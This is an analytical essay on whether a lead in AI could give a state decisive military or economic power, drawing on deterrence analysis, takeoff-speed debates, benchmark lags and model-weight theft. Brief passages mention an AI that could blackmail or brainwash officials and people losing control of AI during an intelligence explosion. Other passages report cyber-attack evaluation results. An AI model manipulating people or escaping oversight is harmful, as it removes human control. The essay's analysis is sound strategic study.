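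States can also prepare. They already keep nuclear systems partly cut off from outside networks and could isolate them further. Some orders have to travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting them with printed tables of random codes as well as encryption. If the sender uses each code only once, no amount of mathematical skill will reveal the next one. But Fearon has no answer to an AI system that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, and remarks that in that case nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

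Better cyberattacks could make war either less or more likely. Fearon points out that commanders who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complex operation, which could make war slightly less likely if both sides are in that position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that a government might enter a confrontation unaware that its systems were already compromised, and that both sides might expect to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how much commanders suspect that their systems have been penetrated.

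A single model could matter more in cyber conflict than anywhere else. Fearon accepts that if only one state can find the flaws in its enemy's software and fix those in its own, its conventional forces could gain a great deal in the short run. The advantage would shrink once the enemy had a comparable model and used it for defence. Claude Mythos Preview's visible lead in cyber skills lasted 23 days, and a lead that short would help only a state whose forces were already in position.

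### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

In a disarming first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same time. AI could help interpret sensor data, but the strike would still depend on thousands of pieces of equipment working as planned, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions.

Small failure rates add up over many targets. If a strike had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9% would raise the overall chance to about 82%, leaving nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives. Without realistic tests, a leader could not tell which of these two success rates a system had. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Fearon doubts that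 any AI system could give a leader enough confidence to attack.

The target can also make the attacker's task harder. It can deploy decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining the sensor data could become impossible for any computer. The target can also move its weapons. If AI makes submarines easy to find at sea, one suggestion is to put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of the forces that hunt them.

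Missile defence faces similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheaper than the missiles they imitate. Even if Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors per missile stopped every missile, they would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia, for example, seems to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was concerned about American missile defence.

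Fearon's countermeasures also take time, and a state that recognised the danger late might not finish them. Fearon accepts that their speed would depend on politics and organisation. But the defender already has forces designed to survive an attack and needs only a few weapons to get through, while the attacker has to build something new and make it work almost perfectly. For a lead of months, Fearon's position seems stronger. No argument can rule out an ability that nobody has thought of, but Fearon complains that useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if one may imagine any power consistent with the laws of physics.

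A lead in AI could still be dangerous without being decisive. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues note that this fear could make states quick to fire even if it were unfounded.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon expects the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield to have similar opportunities against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. China might, for example, use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that once both sides have the technology, it will favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. A lead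 in AI could therefore be decisive against a weak neighbour even if it were nearly useless against the homeland of a nuclear rival.

### Better decisions

AI might also help governments make better decisions. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider how AI affects a state's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings, as well as its military force and resources. Their OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. Using AI to improve decisions needs much less new hardware than a missile shield does, and officials could start asking a new model for advice on the day they got it. They would also need good information, and enough trust in the advice to act on it when it surprised them.

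Fearon argues that intelligence cannot make up for missing information. If a general chooses between attack routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI system can know the result before the order goes out. Fearon thinks it is equally unpredictable whether a war will start in a given year, or turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on so many unseen interactions. AI might improve the simulations that governments use, but there are no real cases to test them on, so leaders could not easily tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

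A state can benefit from better decisions without predicting particular events, just as a good poker player wins over many hands without knowing the other players' cards. Logistics, procurement and diplomacy involve many decisions, so a small advantage in each could add up over years. Nuclear crises are rare, so skill has little chance to outweigh luck. Better judgement therefore helps most when a state keeps its lead for a long time, and no single model is likely to be decisive.

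### Industry and broad adoption

A country that could use AI throughout its economy might become much richer and better armed than its rivals. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how superintelligence might vastly increase industrial productivity and change the distribution of power between states. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most or all work, economic power will depend heavily on how much AI a country can run, much as it now depends on labour. The owner of the best model would therefore also need chips, electricity and factories.

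These take years to build. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Organisations also take time to change. Fearon gives the example of an AI system with a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Someone has to set up the factories and supply chains, and the army then has to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones, even though different parts of the organisation want different things. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, assumes that major economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

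In *Engines of Power* (2021), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which many industries adopt and adapt. They argue from history that these technologies affect military power broadly but late, partly by raising civilian productivity, and that they favour armed forces with a strong industrial base in the technology. Their main example is electricity, which changed war through a great many applications that a country needed engineers and industries to develop. On this view, being first to invent a technology matters less than being able to use it widely.

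Unlike electricity, AI can help design its own applications, so it could shorten some of the delays. It is less clear that AI can make concrete set faster or get rival branches of an army to agree. Fearon suggests that the greatest military benefits may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. Fearon thinks this depends more on the quality of a country's society and government than on its AI, so the country that benefits most need not be the one that trained the best model.

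### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual lead

If turning a lead in AI into power over other states takes years, the lead has to last for years to be worth much. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in capability, so he had to show how one project could stay ahead.

Kokotajlo's argument started from a comparison with chess ratings, in which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state had at least that much advantage over the whole world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for instance, would have been a formidable opponent for the world of 1910. A commenter objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 could not produce enough fuel and steel to supply them. Kokotajlo at first insisted that Germany could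 conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, then conceded that the commenter might be right, in which case supply would have limited what Germany's better technology could achieve.

In the original version of Kokotajlo's toy model, projects could publish some of their ideas and keep others private, and the more ideas a project could use, the faster it found new ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 private ones while its nearest rival has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,050, so the leader finds new ones about 5% faster. If both keep the same share of their discoveries private, the leader's advantage in ideas grows. The leader can use everything the rest of the world publishes, so it does not have to outproduce the rest of the world combined.

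The leader would need to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo thought this possible because the Soviet Union did not build an atomic bomb until four years after the United States, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo argued that an entire economy leaks far more than a single AI project does.

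A secretive project would also need money, and Christiano objected to this part of the argument because a company that sells its technology can spend the income on developing more. In an economy growing as fast as Kokotajlo assumed, investors who funded a secretive project could within a few years be far poorer than those who had invested in companies that sold their products. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project.

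Another problem was the small size of any single project. A commenter pointed out that one spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and soldiers and ruled it three years later. Christiano was willing to accept that a major power might well pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not accept the argument for a company.

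None of the commenters seems to have noticed the mistake Kokotajlo later identified, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If progress becomes ten times as fast and most of it is public, a rival needs less than four months to match a stock of private ideas that would once have taken three years. Faster progress therefore shortens an existing lead, even though it also makes a short lead more valuable. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

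The argument still holds if the leader produces much of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a corporation. That makes secrecy and the concentration of research more important than any one model.

### RAND's model of an economic lead

An economic lead might sustain itself even if the ideas spread. Sytsma, in a report for the American research organisation RAND, calls this a "decisive economic advantage", meaning a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma's model has a leader and a follower, each a country or group of countries, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment (how widely their economies use AI), hardware and income. Some versions also track the gap in other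 capital, such as buildings and machinery.

The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the competition:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad\qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

Here $x$ is the gap in quality and $z$ the gap in deployment. The two $\lambda$ terms say what each gap would do by itself, and a negative value means that it would close as the follower copied and caught up. Deployment improves AI at a rate $\beta$, for example by supplying data, and better AI increases deployment at a rate $\rho$. If both gaps would close by themselves, the lead nevertheless grows when

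$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

In one of Sytsma's examples, both $\lambda$ terms are −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing sustained it. But $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is far above the product of the $\lambda$ terms, 0.04, so the lead grows. In another example, AI progress stalls. The $\lambda$ terms are −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\rho$ is 0.1. The product of $\beta$ and $\rho$ is then 0.005, which is below the product of the $\lambda$ terms, 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

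Rapid deployment soon uses up the available hardware. That might seem to help the follower, but the leader can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres. These allow more deployment, which improves the AI and raises income again. If $\mu$ is the rate at which an income gap widens the hardware gap, and $\lambda_h$ is what the hardware gap would do by itself, the lead grows when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

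With $\beta$ at 0.9, $\mu$ at 0.1 and both $\lambda$ terms at −0.2, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the hardware shortage is not enough to protect the follower. In Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, a lead can also grow because $\lambda_x$ is positive, which means that better AI directly widens the gap in quality.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts. "Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly investment responds when one economy becomes more productive.

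| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 62.0% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly affects whether the lead fades, which depends on the strength of the feedback. A three-month lead can grow without limit if the feedback is strong enough, and a two-year lead can vanish if the feedback is weak. In Sytsma's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, extreme gaps take a median of about ten years to develop with an intelligence explosion, although some take only three, and about 14.5 years without one.

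The percentages are a poor guide to how likely any of this is. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start, and 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from those. The upper limit of 0.50 rests on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software progress, and on Sytsma's assumptions that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying by rivals. There was no historical evidence for $\beta$ and $\rho$, so Sytsma let them take any value from 0 to 1. The equations are useful for working out what would make a lead grow, but the simulations cannot show whether those conditions hold.

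Sytsma is also inconsistent about whether the gap is permanent. The report opens by saying that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent", but concludes that conditions can change and rivals can contest the advantage. The equations fit the conclusion better, because the gap grows only until something weakens the feedback. Sytsma also notes that the gap would eventually stop growing if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, though it might be enormous by then.

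Intervention works much better against leads that arise without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested restrictions on the leader's access to chips and ability to expand, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of those that arose with one. Weaker restrictions imposed earlier often worked better than stronger ones imposed later. But Sytsma assumes the follower imposes these restrictions, and a state that has fallen behind may have no control over the leader's supply of chips.

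The model leaves out alliances and other countries, and it assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human workers completely. Sytsma finds that a lead can still sustain itself if AI replaces workers only imperfectly. A more important limit here is that the model measures income, not whether a richer state could defeat a poorer one. Fearon would say that it could not if the poorer state had a secure nuclear deterrent. A 100-fold income gap would still severely handicap the follower, which might have no hope of catching up even if it were safe from invasion. If the leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower's entire economy produced in ten years.

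Hardware also limits what a follower could gain by matching the leader's model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that the reinvestment loop can continue even if AI technology spreads fairly freely, because the follower still lacks the data centres to use it on the same scale.

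## Why AI progress may contain no decisive step

If a state needs years to turn an AI lead into power over other states, it has to stay ahead through many generations of models. A single model could still be decisive if it put the state so far ahead that rivals could never catch up. Whether any model could do that depends on how much each model improves on the last and how quickly rivals follow.

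### The argument from small steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any one step is large enough. If dominance takes a gap as wide as CL-30 against CL-15, no single model is likely to supply it. The gap is the rival's lag multiplied by the pace of progress:

$$\text{levels ahead} = \text{lag in months} \times \text{new levels per month}$$

If a new level arrives every two months and a rival is four months behind, the leader is two levels ahead. To be fifteen levels ahead at that pace, the leader would need a lead of two and a half years. To be fifteen levels ahead with a four-month lead, a new level would have to arrive about every eight days.

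The argument therefore fails if one step is as large as fifteen ordinary ones, or if ordinary steps come faster than rivals can match them. Automated AI research might produce steps that fast, and the leader could then gain a decisive lead even though no single model was decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect rivals to keep up. They cite work by Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns, where each further gain takes more computing power and data than the last, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up. A follower can also train on the leader's outputs. But if each new model finds algorithms that make the next one much cheaper to train, the leader may not slow down at all. They leave open which effect will be stronger.

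A rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and it might bomb them if it expected to lose everything otherwise. But these countermeasures keep the gap small only if rivals use them. If a state could steal the leader's weights but waits for a better model, the leader has a better chance of pulling away.

One objection is that an intelligence explosion could carry one side up many levels in a short time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this speed would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a state without control of its AI has no decisive advantage. That is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it does not make the leader's rivals any safer, because they could still lose everything to the uncontrolled AI.

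### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Someone who can build a thing can usually build a slightly worse version a little earlier. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) applies this to AI. He expects somebody to have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, probably years before rather than months or decades. The incredibly powerful model would then arrive in a world that weaker models had already transformed, and rivals would have those weaker models.

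This reasoning relies on competition among developers, who want to build the most useful system they can. If an easy change would make AI far more useful, someone has probably already made at least part of it. The reasoning works less well for neglected problems, where a small team can make several breakthroughs before anyone else notices, and for inventions that do nothing until every part is in place. AI is not neglected, and people who expect a sudden jump mostly think that some crucial ability, such as self-improvement, won't work until every part is in place.

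Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy normally grows by about 3%. Nothing like the four-year doubling has happened yet. If AI capable of doubling world output in a year arrived in the next year or two, the takeoff would therefore count as fast, even if test scores had risen smoothly. The name "slow" is slightly misleading, because AI transforms the economy earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, while it is still fairly weak.

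Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is the best-known critic of this view, and he and Christiano discussed the essay point by point in 2021. Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 that once AI systems start improving themselves, progress should either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A system just below the threshold would stop after a few improvements, while a slightly better one would keep improving, much as a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself only above a critical mass. His other main evidence was human evolution, which produced a species that can build rockets even though it is genetically very close to chimpanzees.

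Christiano answers that evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and chimpanzees are not obviously much worse at that than early humans were. If evolution had selected for technological skill, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have become moderately good at technology long before humans appeared. AI developers do select for useful skills, so they are less likely to leave such a large gain undiscovered. On self-improvement, Christiano expects AI that speeds up research a little to come before AI that speeds it up a lot. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI takes over more of the research with each model. This evidence fits Christiano's view so far, but it cannot rule out a later threshold.

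AI Impacts considers several other reasons to expect a jump. One is that software is easy to copy, so the first human-level AI could soon be running in millions of copies. But copying would only magnify a jump, not create one, because the slightly worse model before it would also have been running in millions of copies. Another reason is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea that someone will suddenly discover. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple ideas, but large jumps are rare.

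Uneven skills seem a better reason to expect a jump. To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at most parts. A self-driving car safe enough to go on sale might already be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that people can usually work alongside a new technology before it can replace them, so its strengths come into use early. AI researchers already use models this way. But this works only while people can keep up, and a model that removed the last human bottleneck could still make a sudden difference.

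AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but considers the question open. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A slow takeoff is more likely on that estimate, but a defence ministry could hardly ignore the chance of a fast one.

### What past technologies show

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of normal progress, in five years. AI Impacts calls this a 95-year discontinuity because the progress came 95 years early. It recorded jumps of ten years or more, called those of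 at least 100 years "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break obvious.

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is more of an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate tally, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met the stricter AI Impacts standard, the share would be 8%.

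*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists only ten events that caused the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

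Several of these inventions had to pass a threshold before they could do the task being measured. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case because they coast for most of their flight, so they cannot cross the Atlantic unless they travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the time. Grace points out that anyone following rocket progress could have predicted this jump in speed.

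New physics explains the jumps made by nuclear weapons and the superconductor. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other jumps came from unusual projects with little competition. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought a ship that large was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

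AI has little in common with the odd projects that produced jumps, since many companies spend heavily to improve the same abilities. Jumps were also much more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a product did its main job. AI Impacts found no large jumps in its six trends that measured main-job performance, and no jump of ten years' progress or more in either of its two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition.

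AI models already help with AI research, so some of the gain from automating it has arrived before any model can do the whole job. Years of gradual improvement could still have a sudden effect once a model can, as happened when planes became able to cross the Atlantic. But the jump should be smaller than it was for planes, which contributed nothing to transatlantic travel until they could make the crossing.

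The ten-year cutoff is much too coarse for AI. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, more than four times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. A one-year jump would not appear in the AI Impacts count, but it could matter a great deal to a rival four months behind. The image recognition program AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend in 2012, but it helped start the boom in the methods behind today's AI.

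A huge jump in technology does not have to be decisive. AI Impacts estimates that the atomic bomb was equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier pace, but the American monopoly on it lasted four years.

Grace found that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, rivals should treat a model far above the trend as a warning of faster progress to come.

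### Steps between models in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the models that raised the index's highest score after GPT-5, using Epoch AI's figures for generally available models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Gain on last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.00 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.45 | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 154.19 | 0.74 |
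| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 155.89 | 1.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 156.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157.73 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.35 | 1.62 |

A new record came about every six weeks, and even the largest step equaled only three months of progress at the average rate. Each score has an uncertainty range of around ten points, so no single step is certain, but the overall rise is clear. If each record counted as one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels, which is generous, a rival four months behind would be about three levels behind. Progress would have to be about five times as fast for a four-month lag to equal fifteen levels.

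The clearest recent break in the trend came earlier, in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored about seven points more than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released two months later. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have improved by only six points a year, so this gap equals more than a year of their progress. The new method brought both a jump and a steeper trend, as Grace's finding would suggest. But rivals could soon use it too. In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its reasoning model R1, which scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from five months before.

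Other measures show much larger steps. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, nearly double the next-best scores in its comparison, which were about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

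A test like this can turn a small improvement into a large one, because one bad mistake spoils a whole project. In an invented example, every project has twenty parts and the client rejects it if any part is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 92.5% of the time will complete 21% of the projects, while one that gets each part right 95.7% of the time will complete about 41%. This doubling matters to a customer, since half-finished projects are worth little. A state deciding when to steal a model would also care more about what the model can finish than about how often it gets each part right.

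### How long rivals took to catch up

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a useful measure of how far behind followers are, partly because most of them come from Chinese companies. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, according to Epoch AI. The lag was about three months in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. The followers are keeping up with the best closed models but not overtaking them.

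Eight points would take nearly seven months at the average pace, not four. The figures can differ because the frontier moves in steps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. It had passed GPT-5, then eight and a half months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind if the lag is measured from the first closed model at least as good, but more than eight if it is measured from the last one it had beaten.

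A lag measured this way also does not show how long the follower will need to reach today's best model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. If Claude Fable 5 was an unusually large step, GLM-5.2's successors could need much longer than 3.4 months to match it.

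The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private ones probably give the better estimate. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models have matched.

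Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows that Chinese developers have matched some valuable capabilities of American models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they think nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, but Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks distillation explains less of Chinese developers' progress than many people in Washington believe. However Moonshot built K3, the model reduced the commercial value of being ahead. K3 may still be worse at the hardest tasks, though, and those matter most for automating research.

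The leading American companies are much closer to each other. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Neither company could have trained its model on the answer, so the proofs are better evidence of similar research ability than similar test scores would be. But one company may have had its proof for some time and hurried to publish when the other did, so the shared release date does not show that the models found their proofs on the same day.

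Falling costs also make a lead less valuable. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower who reaches a capability four months late can run it for less than half of what the leader first paid. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year. The leader also benefits from lower costs, but it no longer has the capability to itself.

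### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the small-steps argument because many people thought it had changed cybersecurity overnight. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it scored 68.6% on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. However, the simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the models started with access to them.

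Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could find and fix flaws first. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this effort, Project Glasswing. It reasoned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI could improve substantially within months. The statement that Willison quotes allows for a later release of models with similar abilities, once users could deploy them safely.

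Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

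OpenAI's improvement was just as abrupt. GPT-5.5 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on the expert tasks after seven weeks, but gained just two points on Epoch AI's general index. According to The Decoder, AISI attributes this to cyber skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, OpenAI did not have to discover whatever Anthropic had done, because both companies were improving the same general abilities. Within weeks of each other, they reached the level at which long attacks start to succeed. A model can therefore improve sharply in one skill while improving only slightly overall, and the sharp improvement gives little lasting advantage if rivals are close behind.

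Developers further behind needed much longer to catch up. In April, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the security specialist Alex Stamos, who thought open models would take about six months to catch up at finding software flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open model for cyber work when AISI tested it. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but only like Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

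In October, Epoch AI estimated that the successor model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was available in August, so it probably matches closed models from before Mythos Preview. It could still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stamos was nearly right about the danger, but no open model seems to have matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's combined measure of cyber skills in those six months.

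Mythos Preview was therefore about 16 days ahead of OpenAI but probably more than six months ahead of the best open models. Which lead matters depends on the rival. For a state that relies on its own developers, the longer lead is the relevant one, so having the model in April would gain it much more than 16 days.

### What public scores leave out

Even the 16-day figure compares only the versions that outsiders had seen. Anthropic kept improving Mythos Preview, and AISI later tested a newer version that completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but a rival that had matched the April model may still have been behind Anthropic.

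Outsiders know even less about unreleased models. Epoch AI's data, for instance, contain an entry without a score for an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 but had not released. A developer can use such a model in its own research for months before anyone else can test it. The published lags may therefore be too short, although followers can also have unreleased models.

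A small gap in scores can also mean a large gap in research ability. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that each extra point on Epoch AI's index might make AI research between 9% and 19% more productive. The best closed models lead the best open ones by eight points, over which the gain would compound to between two and four times. A developer with the better model might then do in one month what would take a rival with the same staff and chips two to four months.

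The rival can avoid much of this disadvantage while the better model is on sale, because its researchers can pay to use it. They would lose that option if the leader kept the model for its own research. Rivals might then appear to be catching up on public scores while the real gap was growing.

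## What stolen model weights would give a rival state

If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, rivals cannot buy access to it, but a rival state might still steal the weights. The state would then have as good a model as the leader, at least for a while. How much this helps the state depends on which model it steals and how many chips it has to run it on.

### What a copy contains and lacks

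According to RAND (2024), running stolen weights requires only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into.

By stealing model weights, a rival state would skip the training and save months of work by a world-class team and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member. The months probably matter more than the money to a large state.

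A developer has no control over a stolen copy of its model. It cannot cut off the thief's access, as it could with a customer who misused the model, and the thief can also change the model and build on it. The developer also cannot make the weights secret again. By 2024 at least one model that was among the best of its time had leaked, and RAND describes the leak as irreversible.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee concludes that stolen weights reveal the model's architecture but few of the developer's other secrets. One exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief might be able to learn some of those secrets by questioning the model. A reader of the essay doubted that developers train on such documents. But a model built to do a company's research seems more likely than a chatbot to have been trained on them, so the exception may apply to the models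 a thief would most want.

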